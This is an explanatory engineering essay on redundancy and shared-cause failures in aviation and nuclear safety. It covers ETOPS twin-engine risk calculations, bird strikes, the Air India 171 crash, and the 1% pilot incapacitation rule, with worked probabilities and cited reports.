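The usual countermeasure is to separate the channels with distance or a barrier, so that one event is less likely to reach them all. After the accident, the manufacturer also added a valve that closes off part of one hydraulic system if fluid escapes in the tail, so that the pilots keep some control.

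Separation has limits because channels that do the same job usually have to meet somewhere. All three hydraulic systems had to reach the tail to move the surfaces there. R.G.W. Cherry & Associates describe a circuit in which two switches and two relays feed one motor. Either relay can start the motor, but a single short circuit disables both halves. Doubling the switches also makes a short circuit more likely.

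Engineers also disagree about how much separation is enough. Downer reports that American and European regulators had identically worded rules on separating duplicate wiring in the Boeing 747-400, but the Europeans read theirs more strictly, so Boeing had to redesign the wiring late in the approval process.

A failure can also spread by putting extra load on the second channel, as with the Space Shuttle's tyres. R.G.W. Cherry & Associates allow for this by multiplying the second channel's failure rate by a factor for the extra load. If that rate is low to begin with, the effect can be modest. A channel that normally fails once in 10,000 flights, and ten times as often under the extra load, has a q of one in 1,000, which is still much lower than a typical beta.

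### A shared environment

On 11 March 2011, an earthquake cut off the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan from the electricity grid, and the plant's emergency diesel generators started. Less than an hour later, a tsunami much higher than the plant's defences flooded the site and left only one of its thirteen generators able to supply power. Three reactors melted down. If each generator failed independently once in a hundred uses, a particular twelve would fail together once in 10^24 uses.

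The surviving generator was cooled by air instead of seawater and stood on higher ground than most of the others. It kept two undamaged reactors safe. Two more air-cooled generators also stayed dry, but their different cooling method didn't help because water had flooded the electrical equipment that connected them to the reactors.

A shared environment can disable channels without damaging them. On 1 June 2009, Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330 from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, flew into ice crystals high over the Atlantic. Ice briefly blocked its three airspeed probes, which were all the same model, and the autopilot disconnected because the speed readings were inconsistent. The readings recovered within about a minute, but by then the crew were losing control, and all 228 people on board died. Voting gives little protection against this kind of failure, because two blocked probes can outvote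 one that works.

Diversity among redundant parts can counter shared causes of failure. After the accident, European regulators required airlines to replace at least two of the three probes on such aircraft with another manufacturer's. Probes of different makes may ice up under different conditions, but they are still exposed to the same air. Using different methods of measurement adds more diversity. Downer notes that some aircraft determine their height from air pressure, radar and satellite signals. Even then, severe shaking or moisture could disable several instruments at once.

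Using diverse equipment has drawbacks. R.G.W. Cherry & Associates praise the BAe 146, a small airliner with a battery and with generators driven by its engines, an auxiliary engine and hydraulic pressure, but say designers usually have to use similar equipment in every channel because a less suitable alternative would add weight or expense, or reduce performance. Hauge and colleagues warn that technicians who look after many types of equipment become less familiar with each and may make more mistakes.

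Bad conditions can also disable a backup at the moment they make it necessary. In *Review of the Causal Alpha Factor Method*, Wishart, Kiper and Beckton (2026) examined failures at American nuclear plants caused by extreme environmental stress, such as debris blocking the water intake. From 2006 to 2020 there were 21 shared failures of this kind and about 64 independent ones. They estimate that 22 per cent of failures from this cause disable both components of a pair, about ten times the average for all causes.

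Wishart and colleagues argue that analysts should start with the storm or the debris and work out everything it disables, rather than treat these failures as random. The same debris may force the reactor to shut down and block the cooling water it then needs. This approach seems right for Fukushima as well. The useful figure there is the probability of a wave high enough to reach the diesel generators, because an average beta for such generators is a poor guide to the effect of a flood.

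### Shared supplies

Otherwise separate channels may draw on the same power, fluid or information. Hauge and colleagues describe a fire at an oil and gas installation during which several emergency valves closed too slowly. The valves all received hydraulic pressure from one unit that technicians had recently overhauled, and the overhaul had probably left air in the lines. Staff had at first taken the slow closures for a series of similar valve faults.

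A shared instrument can also defeat redundancy. R.G.W. Cherry & Associates report that one crew switched off every generator on their aircraft because the frequency of the current seemed wrong. The generators were fine, but the single meter the crew used to check all of them was faulty.

When a shared supply fails, every channel it feeds fails too, so the supply can easily account for most of the risk. Suppose two pumps each fail independently once in 10,000 uses. If they share a power supply that fails once in 100,000 uses, the pair stops about a thousand times as often as it would with a perfect supply. Giving each pump its own supply removes this problem, but the two supplies may have a common source further back. On the BAe 146, every source of electricity except the battery depends on the aircraft's fuel.

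Analysts can include a known shared supply as a separate part in the calculation, which is better than counting its failures in beta. Hauge and colleagues recommend this for the hydraulic unit. Analysts have to identify the shared supply first, and in that case it was identified only after a fire and an investigation.

### Shared maintenance

On one test flight, a system meant to prevent a stall pushed the nose down just after take-off. The system had two channels, each with a switch that sensed the position of the slats on the front of the wing. According to R.G.W. Cherry & Associates, someone had adjusted both switches wrongly. Downer describes a similar case in which maintenance staff left the same seals out of all three engines of an airliner.

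Staggered maintenance makes such errors less likely to affect every channel, because different people service the channels at different times. Suppose a mechanic misunderstands a task once in a thousand times and then makes the same mistake on every channel they service. One mechanic servicing both channels on the same night would leave both faulty once in a thousand times, whereas two mechanics working independently would do so once in a million. Servicing the channels on different dates also gives the crew a chance to notice the first mistake before anyone repeats it.

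Better maintenance may be more valuable than it looks next to steel barriers and spare generators. Analysts of the American nuclear events recorded what could have prevented each one, and they named better maintenance most often and physical barriers rarely.

Staggering does not help if both mechanics follow the same faulty instructions. It also cannot remove a design error, which every copy of the equipment has from the start. Design errors were the most common cause of shared failures in the American data from 1997 to 2020.

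## Two engines over an ocean

A twin-engined airliner that loses an engine has no spare until it lands. A runway is usually minutes away over land but may be hours away over an ocean. The safety of everyone on board then depends on q, here the probability that the second engine stops before the aircraft reaches an airport.

### From 60 minutes to six hours

In the 1950s, the FAA required twin-engined airliners to stay close enough to a suitable airport to reach it within 60 minutes on one engine. TU Graz's *Superordinate Issues*, an engineering text on aircraft engine safety, traces this limit to the piston engines of the 1940s, which were much less reliable than jets. If a piston engine stopped once in 3,000 hours, a twin-engined aircraft would lose one engine on about one eight-hour flight in 190. In one of every 3,000 such cases, the other engine would stop within the next hour, so both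 would stop on about two flights in a million. If the nearest airport were three hours away, this would happen three times as often.

Jets made the limit look too strict, and it kept twins off the most direct routes across the oceans. In 1985, the FAA began letting approved combinations of aircraft and engine fly further from an airport, up to 120 minutes at first and 180 minutes from 1988. These rules are called ETOPS, which originally stood for Extended-range Twin-engine Operations. The trade publication Defense Daily reported about 1,000 ETOPS flights a day around 2003. European regulators have since approved the twin-engine Airbus A350 for diversions of up to 370 minutes, or more than six hours on one engine.

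Approval depends on the in-flight shutdown rate, which is how often an engine stops or the crew shuts it down, usually given per 1,000 engine hours. The FAA now requires a rate of 0.05 or less across the world fleet for diversions of up to 120 minutes, 0.02 for up to 180 minutes and 0.01 beyond that. According to Defense Daily, ETOPS aircraft already achieved about 0.01 around 2003, or one shutdown in 100,000 engine hours. At that rate, a fleet making 1,000 eight-hour flights a day has about one shutdown a week.

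The shutdown rate is an imperfect measure of lost thrust. TU Graz reports that auxiliary parts such as oil systems and generators cause more than half of shutdowns, and that many others follow false alarms. A crew down to one engine would probably keep it running despite a doubtful oil warning, so the rate may overstate the risk of losing the second engine. The rate can also understate lost thrust, according to Defense Daily, because a crew can throttle a suspect engine back to idle instead of shutting it down, and the statistics omit these cases.

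### The calculation behind the limit

Suppose the engines on an eight-hour flight just meet the limit of 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 hours, and a diversion would take three hours.

- The two engines run for 16 hours between them, so the probability of a first shutdown is 16 × 0.00002, or 3.2 × 10^-4. That is about one flight in 3,100.
- The remaining engine has to run for three more hours. If it is independent of the first, the probability that it stops in that time is 3 × 0.00002, or 6 × 10^-5.
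- Both engines therefore stop with a probability of 1.9 × 10^-8, about one flight in 52 million.

The calculation is slightly pessimistic, because it treats every shutdown as if it happened at the point furthest from an airport.

Dividing by eight gives 2.4 × 10^-9 per flight hour. According to TU Graz, regulators chose the 0.02 limit to keep catastrophic accidents from the loss of both engines below 3 × 10^-9 per flight hour. The same calculation run backwards from that target gives a limit of 0.022, close to the one they chose. Because the shutdown rate is squared in the calculation and the length of the diversion is not, doubling the diversion to six hours would require a shutdown rate only about 30 per cent lower to keep the risk the same.

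All this assumes that the engines fail independently. Suppose instead that one shutdown in 1,000 has a cause that also stops the other engine, a beta factor of 0.1 per cent. The probability of losing both engines then rises by 3.2 × 10^-4 × 0.001, or 3.2 × 10^-7, to about 3.4 × 10^-7 per flight, which is 18 times the figure for independent engines.

Defense Daily, which credits its calculation to the statistician Pierre Sprey, mistakenly prints a much higher figure for this case, 3.2 × 10^-5, and concludes that a shared cause makes a double shutdown 1,668 times as likely. The calculation gives that figure if one shutdown in ten has a cause that also shuts down the other engine. At 1,000 flights a day, it would mean about 12 double shutdowns a year on ocean routes, and airlines would hardly have kept flying twins there. The corrected figure implies one about every eight years, and full independence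 implies one about every 140 years.

More reliable engines widen the gap between the two assumptions, as the same flight shows at other shutdown rates.

| Shutdowns per 1,000 engine hours | Both stop, if independent | Both stop, if 1 in 1,000 shares its cause | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.2 × 10^-7 | 9.2 × 10^-7 | 8 |
| 0.02 | 1.9 × 10^-8 | 3.4 × 10^-7 | 18 |
| 0.01 | 4.8 × 10^-9 | 1.6 × 10^-7 | 34 |
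| 0.002 | 1.9 × 10^-10 | 3.2 × 10^-8 | 168 |

The third column is optimistic in its lower rows, because beta tends to rise as engines become more reliable.

TU Graz makes a similar comparison for a two-hour flight. The probability that both engines fail independently is 4 in 100 million, which is consistent with each engine failing once in 10,000 hours. If one failure in a hundred throws out fragments that disable the other engine, the probability of losing both rises to 4 in a million. Weather or a fuel shortage that stops both engines adds another 2 in a million. These inputs are illustrative, so real accident records are a better guide to which causes matter.

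### What has stopped every engine

On 24 June 1982, British Airways Flight 9, a Boeing 747, lost all four engines within minutes at 37,000 feet over the Indian Ocean after volcanic ash clogged them. The aircraft glided down out of the cloud, the engines restarted, and the crew landed safely in Jakarta. Downer reports that the industry had thought such a failure so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat signs of one as an instrument fault. This was reasonable if engines fail independently. At 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 hours, the probability that four given engines all stop in a given ten minutes would then be about 10^-22. That calculation didn't apply to Flight 9 because the same ash cloud stopped all four engines.

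The same maintenance mistake can also be made on every engine. In May 1983, Eastern Air Lines Flight 855, a Lockheed TriStar, left Miami for Nassau with the same seals missing from all three engines after maintenance, and all three leaked oil. The crew shut down the centre engine when its oil pressure fell and turned back. Then the other two stopped. The crew restarted the centre engine and landed in Miami, with no deaths.

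Fuel can also link the failures of two engines. In August 2001, Air Transat Flight 236, an Airbus A330 crossing the Atlantic to Lisbon, developed a leak near its right engine. The crew saw that one side held less fuel than the other and opened a valve that let the fuller side supply both engines. The valve exists so that an aircraft flying on one engine can use all its fuel, but here it let fuel from the good side run out through the leak. Both engines stopped, but the crew glided to a runway in the Azores, and everyone survived.

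A crew can also turn a single failure into a double one. Before the Kegworth crash of 1989, a fan blade broke in the left engine and the pilots shut down the right engine. The left engine then ran more smoothly at reduced power, which seemed to confirm their choice. It failed as they approached the runway, and forty-seven people died. The National Research Council cites this type of error as an example of dependence, since only one engine has to malfunction for the aircraft to lose both.

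The FAA's *Continued Airworthiness Assessment Methodology* (2021) lists the most severe engine-related events from 2001 to 2012. It classes ten events on aircraft with high-bypass turbofans, the type of engine on most modern airliners, as losses of power in more than one engine.

| Cause | Events |
|---|---|
| Birds | 3 |
| Ice or hail | 3 |
| Fuel leak | 2 |
| Sand | 1 |
| Separate faults in two engines | 1 |

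Nine of the ten therefore each had a single cause, and the only coincidence happened on a four-engined cargo jet. Shared conditions may have contributed even to that one, since both engines lost power during take-off and the initial climb, when all engines run at high power. Ten events are too few to give a precise ratio, but they fit the calculation above, in which shared causes account for about 94 per cent of double shutdowns even if only one shutdown in 1,000 has a shared cause.

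The list leaves out cases that ended without a serious accident. In March 2001, for example, a United Airlines Boeing 767 briefly lost power in both engines while climbing out of Hawaii, and the crew restarted them. The list also puts some losses of both engines under other headings. In one, the crew of a turboprop shut down one engine after a fire warning, then pulled the fire handle of the other when the warning continued, and the aircraft crashed.

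### How often birds reach both engines

On 15 January 2009, US Airways Flight 1549, an Airbus A320, flew into a flock of Canada geese at about 2,800 feet after leaving LaGuardia airport in New York. Both engines lost almost all their thrust. The crew landed on the Hudson River, and all 155 people on board survived.

The accident led to an unusually detailed study of bird strikes, a cause of failure that engines share. The Aerospace Industries Association's *Bird Ingestion Working Group Report* (2012) covers about 11,300 cases of birds entering engines, which manufacturers and regulators collected from more than 250 million flights between 2000 and January 2009. In 130 cases where the birds' weight was known, birds entered more than one engine, a rate of roughly one flight in two million.

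For engines of the size on Flight 1549, the report counts 159 engine ingestions of identified birds weighing 2.5 to 8 pounds in about 118 million flights. Its rates imply that such birds entered more than one engine on ten of those flights. If one engine had ingested a bird of this size, the probability that another had too was roughly one in ten. If ingestions in different engines had been independent, it would have been less than one in a million. The probability was higher because geese fly in flocks and the engines are only a few metres apart.

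When an engine in this size class swallows a bird of that weight, it loses more than half its thrust about 8.6 per cent of the time. Earlier studies squared this kind of percentage to estimate how often both engines lose power when both swallow birds, which here would give 0.7 per cent. The Aerospace Industries Association rejects the method because both engines usually run at the same power and meet birds of similar weight, so squaring "underestimates the risk".

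Simulations for an earlier bird rule assumed that half of all encounters happen at low power, when the engine keeps running. An average failure rate of 8.6 per cent then means a rate of 17.2 per cent at high power. If both engines are at the same power, both fail in half of 0.172², or 1.5 per cent, of double encounters, which is twice what squaring the average gives. The figure would be higher still if both engines met birds of similar weight.

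Double power losses are too rare to give a useful measured rate for each type of engine, so the report scales the earlier simulations to the new data. For the size class on Flight 1549, this gives 1.02 catastrophes per billion flight hours, just above the target of one. The Aerospace Industries Association considers its method conservative and expects the fleet to meet the target as newer engines replace old ones. The estimate assumes that 18 per cent of multiple power losses end in catastrophe, and a modest reduction in that share would bring it below the target.

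### Air India Flight 171

On 12 June 2025, an Air India Boeing 787 bound for London crashed about half a minute after taking off from Ahmedabad. The crash killed 241 of the 242 people on board and 19 on the ground, according to India TV News' *Pilot error or electronic failure?* (2026).

A month later, Indian investigators said in a preliminary report that the two fuel control switches, one for each engine, had moved from "run" to "cutoff" about a second apart, stopping both engines. The switches then returned to "run" and the engines began to restart, but the aircraft was already too low (The Week, *One year of Air India tragedy*, 2026). On the cockpit recording, one pilot asked the other why he had cut off the fuel, and the other denied doing so.

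Investigators have not publicly established why the switches changed position. In June 2026, they stressed that the preliminary report assigned no blame, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AAIB Issues Interim Statement On Ahmedabad Plane Crash Probe* (2026). In July, the Indian government said investigators had found nothing abnormal in the switches' locking mechanism and were still examining the thrust control module, according to IANS's *No defect found in fuel control switch of Air India plane* (2026). The captain's father is among those asking India's Supreme Court for an independent inquiry, according to The Pioneer's *Final report of AAIB in Ahmedabad plane crash to be filed* (2026). On 18 November 2026, the government told the court that the final report was nearly complete and asked for two or three more weeks, according to Mehta's *Air India AI 171 Crash*.

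The two engine shutdowns were almost certainly linked. At 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 hours, two independent shutdowns would occur within a second of each other during the first minute of only about four flights in 10^15. This calculation does not show whether the link was a person's action or an electrical fault. The locking mechanism was sound, which makes one mechanical explanation less likely but does not show that a pilot moved the switches deliberately.

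Separate switches prevent one slip of the hand from stopping both engines, but one person can still reach both switches. Designers could make it harder to cut off fuel in flight, though a crew with a burning engine needs to do so quickly.

### Keeping one mistake away from both engines

American ETOPS rules forbid an airline to service the same critical system on both engines during one maintenance visit if a mistake could disable them. If the airline cannot avoid this, either a different technician must work on each engine or one technician must work on both under the direct supervision of a second qualified person. In either case, a qualified person must then test the work.

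The rule is meant to prevent errors like the missing seals on Flight 855. It works less well if two mechanics take parts from the same store and both assume the seals are already fitted. The test afterwards matters because it can reveal a mistake no matter who made it.

An airline can run some of these tests on a repair during an ordinary passenger flight, as long as it finishes before the aircraft goes beyond the normal distance from an airport. A task force that reviewed the ETOPS rules in the early 2000s argued that errors such as a badly fitted oil tube tend to show up early in a flight. Defense Daily questions this, citing a Malaysia Airlines Boeing 777 that lost oil from both engines in 1999, hours after take-off. A short check would probably have missed that fault.

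The FAA's review of severe events gives some support to strict maintenance rules. It found multi-engine shutdowns from poor maintenance or similar operational shortfalls among charter, private and other operators, but none among airlines flying under the main US airline regulations. But these groups also differ in money, experience and the age of their aircraft, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of any one rule.

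Regulators also have to allow for the extra load on the remaining engine. In 2018, the FAA cut the permitted diversion time for some Boeing 787s with Rolls-Royce Trent 1000 engines from 330 minutes to 140. Certain compressor blades in these engines could vibrate and crack during long running at high thrust, which is how the remaining engine would run during a diversion. The shutdown rate in normal flight would not have revealed this danger, because it mostly reflects engines that are sharing the load.

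Other precautions deal with particular causes. Under procedures adopted since the Air Transat accident, crews treat an unexplained fuel imbalance as a possible leak. Regulators have tightened requirements on ice in fuel systems and on birds entering the engine core. Most of these changes followed an accident or a near miss, so they protect best against causes that have already occurred.

### Two engines or four

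The case for four engines is strong if failures are independent. Suppose a four-engined aircraft needs two engines to stay up and makes the same eight-hour flight with the same 0.02 shutdown rate. The probability of a first shutdown is 6.4 × 10^-4, twice that of the twin, but the probability that at least two of the other three engines stop during the diversion is about 10^-8. The probability of losing too many engines is therefore 7 × 10^-12, nearly 3,000 times lower than for the twin.

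Shared causes remove nearly all of this advantage. If causes such as ash and fuel problems stop every engine on 3.2 × 10^-7 of flights, whatever the number of engines, the total probability of losing all engines is 3.4 × 10^-7 for the twin and 3.2 × 10^-7 for the four-engined aircraft. The two extra engines then reduce the risk by about 6 per cent. Defense Daily also argues, without giving figures, that correlated failures threaten a Boeing 747 as much as a twin.

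Defenders of four engines can reply that a shared cause need not stop all of them. A flock of birds might disable only two engines, or a mechanic might make a mistake on only one side. An aircraft cruising over an ocean with two of its four engines left is in a much better position than one with none. That advantage is smaller near the ground. The four-engined cargo jet on the FAA's list lost two engines shortly after take-off and crashed with the other two still available.

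Extra engines also bring more shutdowns and more chances that an engine will burst. TU Graz reports that engine trouble forces four-engined aircraft to divert at least as often as comparable twins. According to Defense Daily, only about a quarter of diversions stem from an engine problem. The rest come from other equipment or from events such as a passenger's illness, and extra engines don't help with an illness or a fire in the hold.

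For many years, regulators required a twin on an ETOPS route to carry enough extinguishing agent to suppress a cargo fire for the whole diversion, but did not require this of aircraft with three or four engines on the same route. Part of the twins' good record may therefore come from stricter rules rather than from having fewer engines. The task force recommended one standard for all aircraft on these routes.

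Four engines would be much safer than two over an ocean if each stopped once in 3,000 hours. When engines stop only once in 100,000 hours, the remaining risk comes mostly from what they share, and the evidence gives no clear reason to prefer four. Airlines have largely chosen twins, and Boeing delivered its last four-engine 747 in 2023. But they did so mainly because two large engines cost less to fuel and maintain than four, so their choice is weak evidence of which is safer.

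## Two pilots in the cockpit

An airliner carries two pilots for much the same reason it has two engines, so that if one fails, the other can get everyone down safely. Unlike a second engine, a second pilot can also notice a colleague's mistake and say so. On each flight, one pilot flies while the other, the monitoring pilot, handles the radio, reads out checklists and watches what the flying pilot does.

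If one pilot collapses, the other serves as a duplicate, and q is the probability that this healthy pilot fails to save the aircraft. Safety calculations assume that it is 1 per cent or less. When a pilot makes a mistake, the other serves as a checker, and q is the probability that the mistake goes uncorrected, which is probably much higher.

### The 1% rule

Doctors who certify pilots as fit to fly must decide how much risk of a heart attack is too much. In 1984, a British workshop on heart disease in pilots proposed a limit of 1 per cent a year on an airline pilot's risk of incapacitation, which European regulators later adopted.

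*Acceptable Aeromedical Risk for Pilots* (Evans, 2009) explains where the number comes from. Evans, then head of aviation medicine at the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation agency, starts from a target of at most one fatal accident in ten million flying hours. Any single system, such as the engines or the pilots, may account for at most a tenth of these accidents. Most accidents that pilots cause come from errors, so medical problems may account for only a tenth of the pilots' share. The limit for fatal accidents caused by pilots' medical problems is therefore 10^-9 per hour, the same figure that the FAA applies to a catastrophic failure condition.

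The rest of the calculation shows that a pilot with a 1 per cent risk roughly meets this target:

- A year has 8,760 hours, so 1 per cent a year is about 1.14 × 10^-6 per hour.
- On a one-hour flight, the first three minutes and the last three are critical, because the aircraft is close to the ground. One incapacitation in ten happens in these six minutes.
- In one critical incapacitation out of 100, the other pilot fails to take over and the aircraft crashes.
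- During the rest of the flight, the other pilot always copes.

Multiplying 1.14 × 10^-6 by 0.1 and by 0.01 gives 1.14 × 10^-9 per hour. This figure covers only one of the two pilots. If both were at the limit, the total would be twice as high, but most pilots are well below that limit.

Squaring the hourly risk would give 1.3 × 10^-12, almost 900 times less. This is the probability that both pilots independently collapse within the same hour, and it is so small that the rule leaves it out. A crash is much more likely to happen because a healthy pilot reacts too late or wrongly.

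The value of 0.01 for q is partly a guess. In a simulator study published in 1984, one critical incapacitation in 400 ended in a crash. Crews in a simulator expect something to go wrong, so the rule assumes that crews do four times worse in real flights. The 1 in 400 is also imprecise, because a study of such rare failures records few of them. A single crash in 400 trials, for example, would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about one in 16,000 to one in 70.

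Evans also writes that a second pilot cuts the risk to a thousandth of what it would be with one pilot. Only a factor of 100 comes from the second pilot taking over in a critical phase of flight. The other factor of ten comes from the rule treating nine out of ten incapacitations as harmless because they happen in other phases. A second pilot helps in those cases too, since an aircraft whose only pilot collapses in the cruise still has to land, but the rule assumes that this help never fails. If the remaining pilot failed in one cruise incapacitation out of 1,000, the calculated risk would almost double.

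*Refreshing the “1% Rule” as the Basis for an AAM Acceptable Level* (Greenhaw and Tvaryanas, 2023) recalculated the risk for the FAA, which had not previously used the rule. It assumed an average flight of two hours, with only 3 per cent of that time below 1,500 feet, and tried three values of q.

| q in the critical phase | Fatal accidents per hour, at 1% a year | Yearly risk that would reach 10^-9 per hour |
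|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3.5 × 10^-10 | 2.8% |
| 0.005 | 1.8 × 10^-10 | 5.7% |
| 0.0025 | 0.9 × 10^-10 | 11.4% |

With the lowest q, an airline could employ a pilot with a one-in-nine chance of becoming incapacitated each year. Few passengers would accept that risk, and the figure depends on a simulator result that is four decades old. Greenhaw and Tvaryanas suggest that the FAA and the industry repeat the experiment. Canada already accepts a risk of 2 per cent, or 5 per cent if the pilot flies with a certified safety copilot.

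### How often pilots become incapacitated

Measured rates depend heavily on what researchers count. *In-Flight Medical Incapacitation and Impairment of U.S. Airline Pilots* (DeJohn, Wolbrink and Larcher, 2004) gives a widely quoted rate of 0.45 incapacitations per million flying hours for US airline pilots from 1993 to 1998, less than half of what the 1% rule allows. *Endogenous Risk Factors of Cardiovascular Diseases (CVDs) in Military Professionals* lists published rates for military and commercial flying from 0.10 to 0.77 per million hours.

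Few pilots collapse at work, so Evans and Radcliffe (2012), in *The annual incapacitation rate of commercial pilots*, also counted off-duty cases. They found 40 incapacitations among 16,145 British professional pilots in 2004, or 0.25 per cent. They describe this as a minimum, because pilots did not have to report short illnesses at home. The rate for men rose from about 0.1 per cent below the age of 40 to 0.4 per cent in their fifties and 1.2 per cent in their sixties. The last figure is above the 1 per cent limit, but it is based on only seven cases.

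The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Pilot incapacitation occurrences 2010–2014* (2016) gives a much higher rate of one incapacitation per 34,000 airline flights. If those flights averaged two hours, that is about 15 per million hours, more than 30 times the US rate. Half of the 86 cases were stomach illnesses, and another 13 per cent came from people pointing lasers at the aircraft. Most of the affected pilots stopped work for the rest of the flight, but fewer than one flight in ten turned back or diverted.

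Milder problems seem to be far more common. About 4,200 European pilots gave usable answers on incapacitation in a survey for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). On average, they had noticed subtle incapacitation in a colleague about twice per 1,000 flight hours (Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025, *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs*). That is more than 4,000 times the US rate. The survey did not define subtle incapacitation, so many of these colleagues may just have been very tired.

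Subtle incapacitation also takes longer to notice. In a 1971 experiment, pilots took 90 seconds on average, and sometimes four minutes, to notice when a colleague feigned it. Under the 1% rule, the critical phase at each end of the flight lasts only three minutes. As a standard precaution, a pilot should strongly suspect incapacitation if the other fails to respond properly to two spoken messages (Rutten, Roelen and colleagues, 2024, *Report on pilot incapacitation management*).

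Records of real flights support a low q for takeovers. American investigators recorded 51 incapacitations on scheduled airline flights in the 1980s, and the other pilot landed safely every time. In the same decade, 32 incapacitations on charter and similar flights led to 32 deaths, all on flights with a single pilot. DeJohn and colleagues found two accidents among 50 medical events from the 1990s. One involved an unsuitable contact lens and the other fatigue, and nobody died in either.

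With the 86 Australian cases, that makes 187 events on airline flights without a fatal crash. If q were 1.6 per cent, the chance of seeing no fatal crash in 187 events would be only about 5 per cent. So q is probably below 1.6 per cent over a whole flight, but the records cannot confirm the 0.1 per cent that the rule implies. Many of the events were also stomach upsets in the cruise, which are easier to deal with than a collapse on landing.

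One of the Australian cases was much closer to what the rule is meant to cover. The first officer of a Boeing 787 lost consciousness at the controls just after touching down in Perth, and the aircraft began to veer off the centreline. The captain took over and finished the landing. The first officer died two days later, apparently from a brain aneurysm.

### What incapacitates both pilots

Two pilots share a cockpit and an air supply, and their meals often come from the same kitchen. On one Airbus A380 flight from Dubai, two of the four pilots ate the same type of chicken roll. One had severe diarrhoea eight hours into the flight and the other felt some discomfort. The two who ate something else were fine. Many airlines make the pilots on a flight eat different meals for this reason, which the ATSB considers an effective defence.

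A small risk shared by both pilots would undermine the 1% rule. The rule implies that one incapacitation in 1,000 ends in a crash. If another one in 1,000 had a cause that also disabled the other pilot, the risk of a crash would double.

Rutten and colleagues write that the known accidents involve either something that disabled both pilots or a pilot's suicide. In August 2005, a Helios Airways Boeing 737 failed to pressurise as it climbed out of Cyprus. Both pilots passed out from lack of oxygen, and the aircraft flew on until it ran out of fuel and crashed near Athens, killing all 121 people on board. A third pilot would probably not have helped unless that pilot had recognised the problem in time.

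In March 2015, the co-pilot of a Germanwings Airbus A320 locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew the aircraft into a mountain in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. The captain was healthy and tried to get back in. In this case, the redundant pilot was the danger. A second pilot can stop a colleague who wants to crash the aircraft, but only from inside the cockpit, and adding a pilot also adds a person who might want to crash it.

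The evidence on pilots therefore resembles the evidence on engines. It is so unlikely that both pilots will collapse independently that the risk hardly matters, and the accidents come from bad cabin air or a deliberate act.

### Catching a colleague's mistakes

Mistakes account for most of the risk that pilots bring to a flight, so catching them is a more important part of the second pilot's work than taking over when the other pilot collapses. Second pilots are also worse at catching mistakes, because a wrong number in the flight computer looks much like a right one, while a collapse is usually obvious.

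In 1994, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reviewed 37 airline accidents from 1978 to 1990 in which the crew had played a part. In 31 of them (84 per cent), someone in the crew had failed to notice or challenge an error. This figure does not measure q, because a review of accidents leaves out the errors that crews caught. Even if monitoring pilots caught 99 of every 100 serious errors, investigators would still find a monitoring failure in almost every accident, since they would see only the errors that the pilots missed.

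An observer can count both the errors that crews catch and those they miss. *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit*, a 2010 NASA report by Dismukes and Berman, describes 60 airline flights on which observers noted about 900 departures from procedure, or about 15 per flight. Crews caught fewer than one in five. If the second pilot also missed 80 per cent of the first pilot's dangerous errors, having a second pilot would reduce the number that go uncaught by only a fifth.

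The true figure for dangerous errors is probably much lower. Many of the 900 were small lapses, such as skipping a standard callout, which a pilot may notice and let pass. Errors that would destroy the aircraft if nobody corrected them are too rare to show up in 60 flights, and accident reviews give no rate, so q for these errors remains uncertain.

Even a fairly good checker leaves a lot of risk. Suppose the flying pilot makes one mistake in a million hours that would be fatal if uncaught, and the monitoring pilot misses one in ten of these mistakes. There would then be one fatal accident in ten million hours, which is as many as the target allows from all causes combined. Airliners therefore depend on further protections against mistakes, such as alarms that warn of approaching ground and air traffic controllers who question an odd altitude.

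Rank is one reason pilots let errors pass. The captain was flying in more than 80 per cent of the accidents the NTSB reviewed, although captains and first officers usually share the flying about equally. First officers may find it harder to correct captains than captains do to correct them. But captains may also take the controls more often in difficult conditions, so the figure does not prove that rank was to blame.

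In March 1977, a KLM captain began to take off in fog at Tenerife while another Boeing 747 was still on the runway. The flight engineer asked whether the other aircraft was off the runway. The captain, one of the airline's most senior, said it was, and nobody questioned him further. The collision killed 583 people. Airlines have since trained crews to speak up and captains to listen.

Workload is another reason. In December 1972, the whole crew of an Eastern Air Lines TriStar near Miami was busy with a faulty landing-gear light when the aircraft began a slow descent. Nobody was watching the altitude, and the aircraft crashed in the Everglades, killing 101 people.

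Both pilots can also make the same mistake. At Kegworth, both believed that the right-hand engine was damaged, so neither corrected the other. Two people who read the same instruments and discuss them are less independent than two who reach their conclusions separately, a problem that also affects double checks in hospitals. Discussion allows a pilot who knows better to correct the other, but it can also spread an error between them.

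### One pilot awake in the cruise

Aircraft manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot sleep during the cruise on long flights while the other flies alone. Long-haul flights now often carry a third or fourth pilot so the crew can take turns resting, and the change would let airlines carry fewer pilots. A more ambitious proposal is to have only one pilot on board for the entire flight. European rules currently require two pilots on all jet airliners.

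The manufacturers' case is strongest for the cruise. The autopilot does most of the flying, there is usually time to deal with problems, and one pilot may already fly alone while the other naps in the seat for up to 45 minutes. Airbus told regulators and researchers in 2022 that it aimed to design aircraft able to cope with a drowsy or incapacitated pilot, help the pilot handle system failures and reduce the risk of error. Some small aircraft can already land themselves if the pilot cannot. A pilot who slept during the cruise might also be more alert for the landing.

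The 1% rule treats the cruise as safe because an alert second pilot is sitting next to the first. With the other pilot asleep, q in the cruise is no longer close to zero. To keep the risk below 10^-9 for each hour flown alone, the sleeping colleague and the automatic systems together could fail in no more than about one incapacitation in 1,100 for a pilot at the 1% limit, or about one in 450 for a pilot at the average US rate. No airline has the experience to show that they would be that reliable.

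EASA commissioned a study of whether flights with one pilot resting would be as safe as current ones. Researchers from the Dutch and German aerospace centres reviewed earlier work, surveyed pilots and ran experiments in two simulators. *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) combines the results.

An Airbus A320 simulator was used to study sleep and boredom.

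Crews there handled an engine fire equally well whether or not one pilot had just been resting. This is limited evidence, because the resting pilot was already awake and back in the cockpit when the fire started, and few crews took part. In 80 per cent of crews, pilots reported high fatigue while one pilot was at the controls, and several thought they had briefly fallen asleep. Crews also found it hard to start working as a team again after an interrupted rest.

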